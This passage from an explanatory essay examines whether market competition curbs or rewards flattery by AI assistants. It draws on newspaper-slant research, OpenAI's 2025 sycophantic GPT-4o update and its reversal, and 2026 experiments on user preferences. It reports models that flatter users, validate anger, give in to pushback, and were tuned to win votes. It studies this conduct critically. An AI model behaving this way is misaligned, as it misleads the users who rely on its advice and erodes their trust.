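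The same pattern appears among towns with similar voting records, where a new paper was 28 percentage points less likely to be Republican if the town's existing paper was Republican than if it was Democratic. Competition for readers gave newspapers a reason to differ. When a second Republican paper became available in a town with one paper from each party, the first Republican paper's circulation fell by about 4 per cent relative to the Democratic paper's.

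Gentzkow and colleagues then built a model of readers, advertisers and newspapers, fitted it to the data and changed one thing at a time. The number of newspapers is fixed in the first three rows of the table and can change in the rest.

| Simulation | Towns with papers from both parties | Households reading both parties' papers |
|---|---|---|
| Market as estimated | 143 | 2.9% |
| Papers ignore their rivals when choosing a party | 68 | 1.4% |
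| Papers ignore their readers' politics | 211 | 3.8% |
| One owner for all papers in a town | 62 | 1.1% |
| Papers agree on subscription prices | 157 | 2.1% |
| Papers agree on advertising rates | 225 | 5.2% |
| Best subsidy for each copy sold | 704 | 13.3% |

The model predicts that 143 towns would have papers from both parties, fewer than the 183 that did. It also predicts that without rivalry, the number of such towns would fall by half.

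In the simulated market, 22 per cent of households lived in a town with papers from both parties, but only about one in eight of those households read both. So the 2005 model's most hopeful result, that a reader of two opposed newspapers can recover nearly all the facts, would have directly helped very few people.

The study also found a reason for competitors to differ that was missing from the earlier example of two free assistants, where each user picked only one. In 1924, many readers bought several newspapers, and advertisers paid less for readers they could also reach through another paper. A newspaper earned an estimated $13.47 a year in advertising from someone who read nothing else, but $7.44 from someone who also read a rival. Papers of the same party shared more readers, so a newspaper could protect its advertising income by choosing the other party from its rival. If free assistants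 come to depend on advertising and people use several of them, companies could have a similar reason to make their assistants different.

### Television and the cost of losing advertisers

Television viewers also respond to slant. *News Consumption in the Digital Age* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study by Durante and Knight of Italian public television, which shifted to the right after the 2001 election. Right-leaning viewers watched public channels more, and some left-leaning viewers switched to a public channel that the left still controlled. By switching, these left-leaning viewers partly offset the shift in what they saw.

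Slanted television can also change votes, although most estimates of media persuasion are modest. The review counts Martin and Yurukoglu's 2017 study of cable news among the exceptions. In an experiment, Broockman and Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN for a month. The viewers learned more about politics and moderated several of their attitudes, but these effects largely faded after the payments stopped. This suggests that people can learn from an opposing source but tend not to seek one out on their own.

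News channels compete with entertainment as well as with each other, and what they cover depends partly on which competitor they are trying to beat. Noy and Rao found that cultural issues make up about half of US cable news coverage of political issues, while political advertisements concentrate on the economy. Cultural stories were better at attracting viewers who might otherwise have watched entertainment, and economic stories were better at keeping viewers who might have switched to a rival news channel.

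Competition can also leave less money for reporting. Angelucci and Cagé found that after French television began to carry advertising, French newspapers cut both their subscription prices and the content that took the most journalistic work to produce. American newspapers reduced local news when they lost readers and advertisers to television. When Craigslist drew away classified advertising, the local papers that relied most on those ads cut newsroom staff and covered less local politics. These losses may also affect people who don't read the newspapers. In *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics*, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson (2009) found that one additional newspaper raised turnout in US elections by about 0.3 percentage points.

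Competition doesn't always make news worse. In Norway, Bhuller and colleagues found that broadband internet sharply reduced newspapers' revenue, but local outlets responded by publishing a smaller share of tabloid content and more serious news that readers were unlikely to find elsewhere. A firm that loses its easy income may do better by offering something its new rivals don't.

How a firm measures success also affects what it produces. In a field experiment with a Kenyan news outlet, Balbuzanov and colleagues found that paying writers by the click led to less local news and more attention-grabbing political stories. Yet Martin, Vasserman and Pfiffer studied when readers of a news site ran into a paywall and found that people were highly willing to pay for serious news, including local politics and public health. Click data severely underestimated the demand for investigative reporting.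 A company that judged its assistant only by how long people chatted could similarly underestimate the demand for honest answers.

### Do readers want confirmation or accuracy?

Readers may choose like-minded newspapers because they enjoy having their beliefs confirmed, as the 2005 model assumes, or because they think those newspapers are more accurate, as in the reputation models. Better evidence about which sources are reliable would help readers who want accuracy much more than those who want confirmation.

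In a 2024 experiment, Chopra, Haaland and Roth tried to separate the desire for accuracy from the desire for confirmation. They varied whether people believed that a news outlet slanted its reports to the left, to the right or not at all. Someone who cares only about accuracy should want less news from an outlet that is biased in either direction. Instead, both left-leaning and right-leaning people lost interest only when the bias favored the other side. Capozza and colleagues, two of whom ran the experiment, report an estimate that readers give about equal weight to confirmation and accuracy. This roughly resembles the earlier examples in which readers wanted a report halfway between the data and their own belief.

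An earlier experiment by the same three researchers also suggests that people want more than accuracy from news. Adding fact-checking to a news source convinced people that it was more accurate, but barely increased demand among those who already shared its politics.

In a more recent and more encouraging experiment, Chopra and colleagues built a news app that used generative AI to rewrite articles on request. Users could make a story simpler, more entertaining or less opinionated, or change its political perspective. The most popular option by far was "Facts Only", which removed opinion, and far fewer people asked for a version that matched their politics. According to the review, this suggests that many people choose like-minded news mainly because they trust it more.

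Results from the app may understate how much people like having their views confirmed. Few people would admit, even to themselves, that they want a slanted article, which makes it harder to ask for one than to choose a newspaper that happens to be slanted. When Bursztyn and colleagues offered television viewers meaningful rewards for learning objective facts, viewers across the political spectrum still chose opinion programmes over straight news. The app's users were more satisfied but did not read more, so a publisher that earned money from reading time would have gained little by offering "Facts Only".

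People may also follow worse news sources than they want to. On Facebook, Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman found that users followed pages that were more extreme and less reliable than the ones they said they wanted. Some had never updated the list of pages they followed, and many misjudged which sources were reliable. Asking them to choose again made their news less slanted, and the effect lasted. Information about reliability also improved their choices. A company that studied only which pages these people followed would overestimate how much slant they wanted.

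Readers recognise the truth better than many accounts of misinformation suggest. Angelucci and Prat showed Americans a true and an invented version of major political stories. People confidently picked the true one in 47 per cent of cases and the invented one in 3 per cent, and were unsure in the rest. But these events were widely reported. Nobody reports on whether a particular tenant should wait a year to move, so a user who asks an assistant about this has much less to compare the answer with.

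### What carries over to assistants

The strongest finding, that newspapers follow their customers' politics, probably applies to assistants too, but with a different result. A local newspaper serves one town, which may lean heavily one way. A general assistant serves people of every political leaning, so if it gave everyone the same answers, following its customers' politics would keep it near the middle. In this respect it resembles the big-city papers that became independent more than the local monopolies in the 2010 study.

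The finding that owners have little influence on a newspaper's slant is less likely to hold for AI assistants. News coverage was a newspaper's main product, so a paper that strayed from its readers' politics risked losing them. People choose an assistant for many purposes, so an owner who used one to promote a view might lose few customers.

Rival assistants may well choose different political positions, as the newspapers of 1924 did, but few people are likely to consult both sides. Even in towns with two papers, most households didn't read both, and most firms in the Azure data relied on one AI model for nearly all their work.

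High fixed costs kept most towns from having many newspapers. Training a leading model is also expensive, but changing its manner or slant through a system prompt is cheap. A new political assistant therefore doesn't need its own model, so there could be many slants even if only a few companies train models. Judging an assistant by its average slant may also be misleading. Braghieri and colleagues scored online news articles from the 100 most-visited US outlets and found that two thirds of the variation in slant was between articles from the same outlet. An assistant that answers thousands of different questions could easily vary as much.

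The benefits of competition that depend on newspapers being public are the hardest to reproduce. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008), in *Competition and Truth in the Market for News*, describe how the US government obtained a court order in 1971 to stop the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The man who had leaked them gave copies to the Washington Post, which published them. In 2004, CBS agreed to a military request to delay its report on the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, but broadcast it after learning that the New Yorker was about to publish some of the photographs.

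Besley and Prat use a model to explain why competition makes it harder for a government to suppress a story. The government must pay each newspaper at least as much as that paper would earn by being the only one to print the story. Silencing ten newspapers therefore costs ten times as much as silencing one, and a single refusal makes all the other payments worthless.

This works because one report is enough to inform everyone. But if an assistant tells a user that she was right about her flatmate, no rival sees the answer, and an honest reply to somebody else does not correct it. Researchers can put the same question to several assistants, and users can post bad answers online, but these checks are most likely to catch faults that many people notice at once. Rivals have much less to expose when a company flatters each user a little, in private.

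## ChatGPT's changes of personality, 2025 to 2026

People are most likely to notice flattery when a company introduces it for all users at once, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI withdrew the change within days. In August it replaced a warm model with a more reserved one, then restored the old model for paying users within a week. The evidence is weaker than headlines suggested, both that customers rejected flattery in April and that they demanded its return in August.

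### The April 2025 update

GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out a new version, which its *ChatGPT release notes* described as more proactive, with subtle changes to how it responded. Fortune (2025) reported that users posted many examples of its overeager tone on social media. As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

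OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a later, longer account, it explained that during training it scores a model's answers with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and decides how much each signal counts. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with other changes, including ones involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

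A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose the model can either correct the tenant who expects rents to fall or agree with her. The main signal scores the correction 0.8 and the agreement 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.8. If the thumbs signal has a weight *w* and the main signal has the rest, training favours the correction when

0.2(1 − *w*) > 0.3*w*

which holds when *w* is below 0.4. Suppose *w* starts at 0.25 and two separate changes each add 0.1. Either change alone leaves the correction ahead. Together they raise *w* to 0.45, and the model learns to agree.

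OpenAI's checks before launch mostly looked good. It gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it when their ratings, choices between answers and usage were compared with those for the old version. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded well. OpenAI later said that launching it was the wrong decision.

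The same update therefore passed a test of demand and failed in public a few days later. Both results may be accurate. A thumbs-up records a user's reaction to one answer, and someone who enjoys a compliment at first may be tired of them within days. Posts on social media also showed users the compliments ChatGPT gave other people, which made it obvious that the praise meant little.

We can't tell from the complaints how the average user felt, because people who post are not a random sample. OpenAI also reversed the update too quickly for anyone to see whether subscribers would have left. It may have feared for its reputation, but it also described the behaviour as a safety concern, citing mental health and emotional over-reliance. It therefore had reasons to act other than competition.

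OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let personality problems block a release even when user tests looked good. The second promise matters more because it commits the company to holding back a model that users like. Outsiders can't easily check whether it has done so.

### Votes between two answers

Public leaderboards give companies another measure of approval. Voters on Chatbot Arena compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and the site turns their votes into ratings. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64 per cent of the votes when the two are compared. A high rating is good publicity, so a company has a reason to please voters who may never become its customers.

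About three weeks before OpenAI's update, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a rating of 1417, the second highest on Chatbot Arena. But Meta had earned that rating with an experimental chat version, which wrote long, chatty answers full of emoji, and had released a different version to the public. The site's operators said Meta should have made this clearer, and published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could read the answers. When they added the public version, it ranked about 32nd. The two versions may have differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that tuning a model for voters can win it many votes.

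Later that month Singh, Nan and colleagues criticised the site's rules in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) and found that Meta had tested 27 versions privately before the Llama 4 release. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score benefits from luck. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. The company can also learn from private testing which manner voters like best, and more precise ratings would not remove that advantage. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis and replied that any company could test models privately.

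Chatbot Arena already had a partial remedy. In August 2024 it had introduced a correction for style, which it later made the default. The correction estimates how much voters reward length, headings, lists and bold type, and removes that part from the ratings:

log-odds that A beats B = (quality of A − quality of B) + β × (style of A − style of B)

Here β is the estimated effect of style. By Fradkin and colleagues' estimate, noticeably longer answers would be enough on their own for a model to win 60 per cent of its contests. A model that gave such answers and won 60 per cent would therefore have no lead left after the correction.

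Meta's experimental version still came fifth with this correction, far above the public version's eventual rank. Either something other than length and formatting was winning votes, or the correction was too weak. The correction also doesn't adjust for agreement, which Arena's voters tend to favour, so a model that tells voters they are right in a short, plain answer keeps the votes it gains that way.

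Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and short user tests have the same weakness as Arena's votes, because users give this feedback before they have acted on the advice. It can also mislead a company about its own interests. OpenAI's user tests did not predict the complaints that arrived within days.

### The return of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Willison (2025) noted on his blog that consumers lost GPT-4o and the other older models as soon as they received the new one, with no notice period. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. On 8 August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o while the company watched usage. By 12 August GPT-4o was back in the menu for all paying users.

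Many of these users missed GPT-4o's manner. Altman acknowledged that many people use ChatGPT as a sort of therapist or life coach, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*. He also said it was a mistake to suddenly remove models that people relied on in their work.

But the protest was about more than warmth. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reported developers' complaints about performance alongside users' grief over lost companions. GPT-5 relied on an automatic switch to send each question to a faster or a more thorough model. In an announcement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman said the switch had broken for part of the first day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Users were also unhappy about message limits, which OpenAI raised the same week. The protest therefore doesn't show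 how many people would have objected if GPT-5 had worked properly and differed from GPT-4o only in tone.

Some of the protesters may have wanted a familiar model more than a flattering one. People who had spent months learning how GPT-4o responded would have lost that familiarity even if its replacement had been just as warm. On the day GPT-5 arrived, ChatGPT gained four optional personalities: a sarcastic Cynic, an emotionless Robot, a playful Nerd and a warm, laid-back Listener. Listener might have satisfied more users if they had simply wanted warmth, although many probably never found the setting and it may have been a poor imitation of GPT-4o.

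Some users found GPT-5 too agreeable rather than too cold. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, mentioned earlier, covers Reddit discussions by about 54,000 users from July to December 2025. It quotes a user with health anxiety who said that ChatGPT 5 "agrees with everything" and supplied alarming illness figures without question. Another complained that the model praised every question before answering it. But others, especially people who were isolated or dealing with trauma, sought affirmation. The researchers found posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so the study shows the range of opinions but not how common each one was.

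Users' memories of the models are also unreliable. One person in the study remembered GPT-4o as objective in April and too agreeable after May, but according to OpenAI's record, the most flattering version appeared in April and was gone before May.

In the earlier model of competition between assistants, a minority willing to pay could keep an honest company in business. In August 2025, the same mechanism helped bring back GPT-4o, a model known for flattery. OpenAI restored it only for paying users, which kept their subscriptions without changing the default for everyone else.

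### Warmer models and more settings

On 15 August, OpenAI also changed the default, making GPT-5 warmer because, it said, users had found it too reserved and professional. The new version would add small acknowledgements such as "Good question" or "Great start". OpenAI said its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy, which the same announcement defined as excessive flattery that can feel insincere. That definition doesn't cover changes in the substance of an answer, and we don't know from the announcement whether the tests would have detected a model that agreed with users more often in a sincere tone.

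Some users disliked even this. One complained in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, that "Great question!" had begun to appear in answers. According to VentureBeat, Altman had promised a personality warmer than GPT-5's but less polarising than GPT-4o's, with customisation for each user as the longer-term answer.

In November 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) described the model's most-used version as warmer, and Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) observed that users had "openly rebelled" when ChatGPT's personality changed. The update also added styles, including Friendly, Candid and Quirky. Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, argued in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that a single default can't meet everyone's needs. Separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm followed in December, along with others for emoji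 and for headings and lists.

OpenAI had made the same argument in April, saying that no single default could suit 500 million weekly users. In the earlier model's terms, the company was spreading its own products along the line from blunt to warm instead of leaving the ends to rivals. This should make users less likely to leave over tone. It does less about the substance of the advice, since a user who picks Candid still can't easily check it.

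### How many people still chose GPT-4o

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users fifteen days' notice. Altman had promised plenty of notice before any retirement. The company said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that most usage had moved to GPT-5.2. It also said that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

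The 0.1 per cent figure is the best public evidence of how many people still chose GPT-4o, but it probably understates the model's popularity among people who had a choice. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026), only paying subscribers could use the menu of models. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those with a choice. Subscribers also had to select GPT-4o, whereas the newer model was the default.

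From October 2025, ChatGPT also passed the sensitive parts of a conversation to GPT-5 Instant if the conversation showed signs of acute distress and was with GPT-4o or another older model that answers without a separate reasoning stage. Some of the people most attached to GPT-4o were therefore choosing a model that no longer handled all of their most personal conversations.

*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the 0.1 per cent at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. That is close to the lowest plausible number. In September 2025 OpenAI reported more than 700 million weekly users, who would average 100 million a day even if each used ChatGPT on only one day a week. If nearly all of them used it daily, 0.1 per cent would be about 700,000 people. At the Plus price of $20 a month, the group would have been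 paying between $2 million and $14 million a month. Losing all of them would hardly have threatened OpenAI, but there were enough of them to protest loudly.

Their attachment was unusually strong. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes users begging Altman to keep the model, and sending thousands of messages about it during his appearance on a live podcast. Some objected to GPT-5.2's added safeguards, which discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o. Others set up their own versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's service for developers, where it was still available. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) reports a separate OpenAI estimate that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's 700 million users, or about a million people, send messages suggesting heightened emotional attachment to it. That is similar to the number who chose GPT-4o, though they may not be the same people.

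### Did anyone leave?

A company loses little from an angry user unless she stops paying or using the product. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) links GPT-4o's return to cancellations in its headline, but there seems to be no public count of how many subscribers cancelled or came back. Some users in the Reddit study pasted the same request into Claude or Gemini and got criticism where ChatGPT had given praise. This is a useful check, but people can do it without giving up ChatGPT.

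ChatGPT's weekly users grew throughout, from 500 million in April 2025 to more than 700 million in September, and OpenAI has since reported 1.2 billion. So neither episode caused a mass departure, though a small one could go unnoticed amid this much growth. If 3 million people had left over GPT-4o in August, the weekly total would have been less than half a per cent lower. Most of these users were also on free plans and had no access to GPT-4o after August, even if they wanted it. It would be much more informative to know how many subscribers left in the weeks around each change, a figure OpenAI presumably has, and where they went.

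Without them, the claim that the market punished flattery rests on a reversal that happened before the market had time to respond. The claim still has some support, because the backlash was broad, people noticed the flattery unprompted, and OpenAI changed its procedures afterwards. But this evidence applies only to flattery that users could see. An update that agreed with people slightly more often, without the gushing tone, might have passed the same tests and drawn no complaints.

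The claim that the market forced flattery's return is better supported by what OpenAI did than by the number of people involved. OpenAI restored the model within days, made its successors warmer and said openly that it was responding to feedback. But it had already removed the April update from the version it restored, and it never brought that update back. The successors were warmer in tone, but the release notes are not enough to establish whether they also agreed with users more. Experiments that compare assistants side by side are better suited to answering that question.

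Competition may have mattered less in both episodes than the two readings imply. OpenAI was responding to its own users, and it didn't mention losing them to rivals in its public explanations. A monopolist that feared bad publicity, or lawsuits over harm to vulnerable users, might have made much the same decisions. OpenAI surely knew that users, especially subscribers, might leave, but the public record doesn't show how much this affected its decisions.

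### ChatGPT's manner in 2026

After retiring GPT-4o, OpenAI kept adjusting ChatGPT's default manner in small steps. These are the main changes described in the release notes for 2026.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 22 January | More conversational, and better at adapting its tone |
| 10 February | More measured and grounded |
| 3 March | Fewer caveats and needless dead ends |
| 16 March | Fewer teasers, such as "You'll never believe…" |
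| 5 May | Tighter answers, with fewer emoji and unnecessary follow-up questions |
| 28 May | More natural in everyday conversation, with fewer long or bullet-heavy answers |
| 24 June | Better at adapting when users push back on an answer |

These changes don't show a steady drift toward warmth. The January and February changes, less than three weeks apart, moved the personality in somewhat different directions, and several of the others removed habits that annoyed people or wasted their time. The March change to teasers is the most interesting evidence about incentives. OpenAI had begun testing advertisements on its cheaper plans in February, which gave it a reason to want longer conversations. Five weeks later, it cut back on teaser phrases, which plausibly made conversations longer. This one change doesn't rule out pressure to increase engagement, but it is hard to explain if engagement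 was all the company cared about.

The August protest affected how OpenAI replaces models. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported that paying users could keep the previous model for three months after GPT-5.5 Instant became the default in May 2026, and OpenAI says it will generally do the same for other models. It also dropped Nerdy from its choice of styles in March. In October, GPT-6 became the standard model for chat. The announcement was about charts, calculators and other interactive elements, and didn't mention warmth.

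By then the default had become only one influence on how ChatGPT sounded to each user. According to OpenAI's help pages, a saved memory, such as a preference for serious answers, may override the style a user has picked, and instructions during a conversation can change it again. Since May 2026, answers for paying users have also drawn more on their past chats and files.

The June change is most worth testing for sycophancy. According to the release notes, the model should adapt when a user pushes back "instead of repeating its original approach". That is an improvement if the tenant objects that her lease ends sooner than the model assumed. If she objects only because she still believes rents will fall, the model should repeat its original answer, perhaps with a better explanation. But if it gives in, she is likely to rate the conversation just as highly as in the first case.

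## Experiments on whether users choose flattery

When a company replaces a model, many things change at once. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to assistants that differ mainly in how agreeable they are. Two large 2026 experiments of this kind appear to contradict each other. In one, people trusted an AI more and were more willing to use it again when it took their side. In the other, people rated a more sycophantic AI slightly lower than an ordinary one. The experiments compared different things, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

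### Approval and disapproval in a quarrel

Before running their experiments, Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 AI models endorse what people have done. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements describing harmful or dishonest acts. For the requests for advice and the statements, they counted only answers that clearly approved or disapproved. Most answers did neither, and the typical model gave 885 clear answers to the requests for advice.

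Their headline result, that models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did, appears to be a difference in percentage points, though it is easily misread as a relative increase. Humans endorsed the user's action in 39 per cent of the advice requests, and the paper's chart shows the models' rate as 48 points higher, or about 87 per cent, which is more than twice the human rate. A relative increase of 48 per cent would have made it 58 per cent. For the Reddit posts, the human rate was zero, so the difference can only be in points. The models' rate was 51 per cent for those posts and 47 per cent for the harmful statements, and the average of 48, 51 and 47 is about 49.

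About two thirds of the 2,405 participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from Reddit and read a single reply. The other 800 recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight turns. Cheng and colleagues instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the person's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

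After the live chat, people whose AI had sided with them felt about 25 per cent more in the right than those whose AI had not, and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger for imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply from the AI, compared with 50 per cent after an approving one.

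People also preferred the approving AI. In the live chat, they rated its answers 9 per cent higher and its competence 8 per cent higher, and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again for similar questions. The last figure measures only a stated intention, though, and nobody had to choose between the two versions.

In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, some participants read a warm, casual version of the reply and others read a more machine-like one. The tone had no detectable effect on how strongly they felt they were in the right or on their willingness to make amends. Whether the reply approved of their actions mattered much more. Participants also described the approving AI as objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one, so many of them seem to have been naive users.

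### Thirty decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,510 Americans ten decision tasks each from a set of thirty, such as dividing $3 with a stranger, splitting money between savings and an investment fund, or estimating a tax bill. For each task, participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or chatted with an AI for about three minutes before deciding. Some chats used an ordinary assistant designed to resemble ChatGPT, while others used a version with an extra instruction to help participants feel confident about the way they were leaning. Everyone did some tasks in each of the three conditions.

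The ordinary assistant was clearly sycophantic, since 62 per cent of its arguments supported the user's leaning, but it still brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Without a chat, their choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how widely people's choices normally vary). The ordinary assistant narrowed this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. The more sycophantic version supported the user with 77 per cent of its arguments, and the gap was about the same as without a chat.

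Most experts had predicted otherwise. Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82 per cent expected sycophantic advice to push people further apart.

Convergence isn't always an improvement, since a generous person and a selfish one can both move toward the middle without either making a better decision. But on tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary assistant also made people more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations. Choices converged more when the AI stated more facts, which suggests people learned something despite the slant.

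After each chat, participants said whether they wanted to keep the same chatbot or switch to a different one for a later task. For a randomly chosen 1 per cent of them, one of these choices took effect, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly. They wanted to keep the more sycophantic version 1.5 percentage points less often than the ordinary one, a difference that could be due to chance. On five-point scales, they also rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. The underlying model mattered more, as the share who wanted to keep GPT-5.2 was over 5 percentage points higher than the share for the older GPT-4o. A company competing for these users would have gained more from a better model than from any change in flattery the experiment tested.

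### Where approval stops rising

Both results can be right if people dislike an assistant that opposes them but gain little from one that flatters them more than usual. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* compared a wider range of assistants. In one experiment, 200 people discussed three policy questions, including whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The objective version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful. The default version had no special instructions, and the other two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic.

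The researchers separately tested how well each version stuck to correct answers when a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong one. The table's last two columns show how much higher people rated each version than the objective one on five-point scales.

| Version | Correct after repeated challenges | Satisfaction | Respectfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Default | 59.6% | +0.64 | +0.78 |
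| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.47 | +0.71 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.52 | +0.81 |

Ratings rose from the objective version to the default and then levelled off, while accuracy kept falling. A company that made its assistant more sycophantic than the default would have lost a great deal of accuracy for no measurable gain in approval, though it would also have lost approval by making the assistant more accurate.

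Only about 50 people used each version, so the experiment could have missed small differences among the three more agreeable assistants. The objective version may also have seemed colder, because the instructions didn't vary agreement and tone separately. The researchers measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so we can't conclude that anyone knowingly preferred a wrong answer.

The objective version may have received lower ratings partly because it made people doubt themselves. Their confidence in their opinion fell in 14 per cent of discussions with it, compared with 4 per cent for the default. An honest adviser should sometimes have this effect, though users may dislike it.

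A made-up example shows how a preferred level of agreement could produce both of the 2026 results. Suppose a user likes an assistant best when 65 per cent of its arguments support her, and her liking falls with the square of the distance from that level, as in the earlier models of taste. An ordinary assistant at 62 per cent loses 9 points, a more sycophantic one at 77 per cent loses 144, and a disapproving one at 10 per cent loses 3,025. Someone who compared the sycophantic assistant with the disapproving one would conclude that people want flattery, while someone who compared it with the ordinary one would conclude that they don't.

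Preferences also differ between people. In a choice experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 per cent picked the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. People who picked the challenging assistant were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

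The majority preference for flattery is bad for honest companies, but 45 per cent of the market would be more than enough to sustain them. However, these people had just tried all three assistants, one after another. Most users never make such a comparison, so some who would prefer a less agreeable assistant may never find out.

### What else differs between the experiments

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, everyone got either an approving or a disapproving reply from the AI, so we can't tell whether the approving replies made people more stubborn than they had been or the disapproving ones made them more contrite. The researchers considered a neutral reply, but found that people often read it as mild approval.

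There is some evidence that the comparison matters. The researchers who ran the three-way choice experiment also had 1,099 people talk through conflicts with the help of either a sycophantic or a neutral AI. After one conversation, the sycophantic AI had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues measured different things, whether people felt in the right and wanted to apologise, so this result doesn't overturn their findings. But it suggests that replacing a sycophantic AI with an ordinary neutral one might reduce the harm less than a comparison with a disapproving AI implies.

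The topic matters too. A user who asks for help with a tax bill will learn something about tax even from a sycophantic AI. She has less to learn when she asks about a quarrel, because the AI has only her side of the story. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and other tasks, but their moral tasks were mostly about things like sharing money with strangers. They didn't ask anyone to admit hurting a friend, and they acknowledge that sycophancy may do more harm when a person's identity is at stake.

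Political opinions are another such case. Conlon and Schwardmann describe an experiment by Rathje and colleagues on four polarising issues, in which standard AI models had no effect on people's attitudes, but models instructed to be sycophantic or to disagree sometimes did. According to *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, the sycophantic conversations made people's views more extreme and more certain. This effect came mostly from one-sided facts, while people's enjoyment came mostly from validating language. In principle, then, a company could sell the validating language without much of the harm.

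Effects may also build up over time. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports the longest of these experiments, in which 1,364 Americans either used no AI or discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging one every other day for three weeks. People felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic AI, although it had no memory of earlier conversations. But they didn't feel better after later chats than after the first ones.

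Over the three weeks, users of the sycophantic AI reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent just as much time with other people. Users of the neutral AI felt more understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points, but for users of the sycophantic AI this gap was only 0.13. The smaller gap statistically accounted for about 40 per cent of the difference in satisfaction. That difference is small, and the researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, so the result needs replicating. If it holds up, flattering assistants could weaken their own competition, because friends and family also give advice.

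### Users who discount flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that sycophantic advice brings people together because users expect some flattery and allow for it, much as a shopper allows for a salesman's enthusiasm. The model in their appendix shows how this would work.

Two users want to know the same number. One expects it to be high and the other expects it to be low. The AI has its own estimate, *s*, but it shifts what it tells each user in the direction she is leaning. Its message is

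*m* = *s* + β*d*

where β is how sycophantic it is, and *d* is +1 for the user who leans high and −1 for the user who leans low. Each user believes that the AI's usual level of sycophancy is β̄. She subtracts the shift she expects and takes a weighted average of the result and her prior, μ:

new estimate = (1 − *w*)μ + *w*(*m* − β̄*d*)

Suppose the tenant expects rents to fall by 10 per cent, and her neighbour expects them to rise by 10 per cent. The AI's estimate is a rise of 2 per cent, and β is 3. It tells the tenant that rents will fall by 1 per cent and tells the neighbour that they will rise by 5 per cent. If both know about the shift, each works out that the estimate is a rise of 2 per cent. With *w* = ½, the tenant now expects a fall of 4 per cent and the neighbour a rise of 6 per cent. The gap between them has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 10, as it would have with an honest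 AI.

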